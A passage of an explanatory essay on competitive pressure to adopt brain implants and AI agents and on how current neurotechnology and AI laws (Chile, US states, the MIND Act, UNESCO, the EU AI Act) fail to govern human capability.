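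Competition can also push people into amplification they don't want. Suppose two consultants each earn 100. An implant costs 20 and lets its owner take 40 of the other's business, but doesn't increase their combined earnings. If only one gets it, she has 120 and her rival has 60. If both do, they have 80 each. Each is better off getting the implant whatever the other decides, so both get it and end up with less than the 100 they started with.

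If the implant also helped each consultant do 50 worth of new work, both would end up with 130. They would still be under pressure to have surgery, but at least they would gain from it. Much of the argument about enhancement depends on which case is more realistic, and for most uses of AI it is too early to tell. The software company that set out to double its output got much more code, but the four app marketplaces showed no increase in the total use of new apps, which looks uncomfortably like the first case.

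Erler and Müller think pressure to accept risky implants is most likely in armies, because soldiers have to obey orders. They don't expect it to become a serious problem for civilians in the foreseeable future. They are more worried about devices that need no surgery. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, and employers have shown interest in similar equipment. The readings may be unreliable, and even an accurate one may not show whether a worker is concentrating on the job or on a phone, so a worker could lose a bonus unfairly.

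The pressure to use AI is already stronger than the pressure to get an implant, though it rarely involves force. A programmer who refuses to use agents may find that her colleagues finish more work. This is less serious than pressure to have an operation, because she can stop using agents at any time, while removing an implant requires surgery. But if her employer now expects twice as much code from everyone, she may not really be free to stop.

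### What does the law cover?

New laws on neurotechnology are mostly about privacy, and the Paradromics participant's case shows why they are needed. Angle, the company's head, says its device can detect words whether she tries to say them, imagines saying them or only hears them. She would have good reason to object if an insurer bought the device's recordings.

Chile was the first country to act, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a headset he had bought.

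In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado generally requires a company to get consent before it processes such data, while California gives people a right to limit some uses. The MIND Act, a federal bill that three senators introduced in September 2025, would instruct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend how to protect it, but wouldn't regulate companies directly.

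UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It recommends that governments keep neurotechnology affordable and inclusive, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. But it isn't binding, and it doesn't limit how capable a device may make its user.

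None of these rules would restrain an amplified person who had consented and kept her brain data private. Most wouldn't apply to the engineer, because she controls her agents with a keyboard. The law would protect a drone operator's headband data better than it would protect the public from what he could do with the drones.

Other laws come closer to governing capability. Medical regulators decide what a company may sell an implant for, which is why a healthy person can't order NEO. But they judge whether a device is safe and effective for the patient, and an implant that let its owner dominate everyone else could pass that test. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing serious risks, but it doesn't regulate the total power of someone who rents ten thousand copies of a model.

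It makes more sense to regulate particular abilities that are dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computers, than to limit by law how able a person may become. Nobody could measure overall ability fairly, and a limit might punish a gifted scientist for being good at her job. The law should also set rules for who gets the dangerous abilities first, which AI developers now mostly decide themselves. If Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't give early access to a company that supplies hospital software, that company has no legal right to it.
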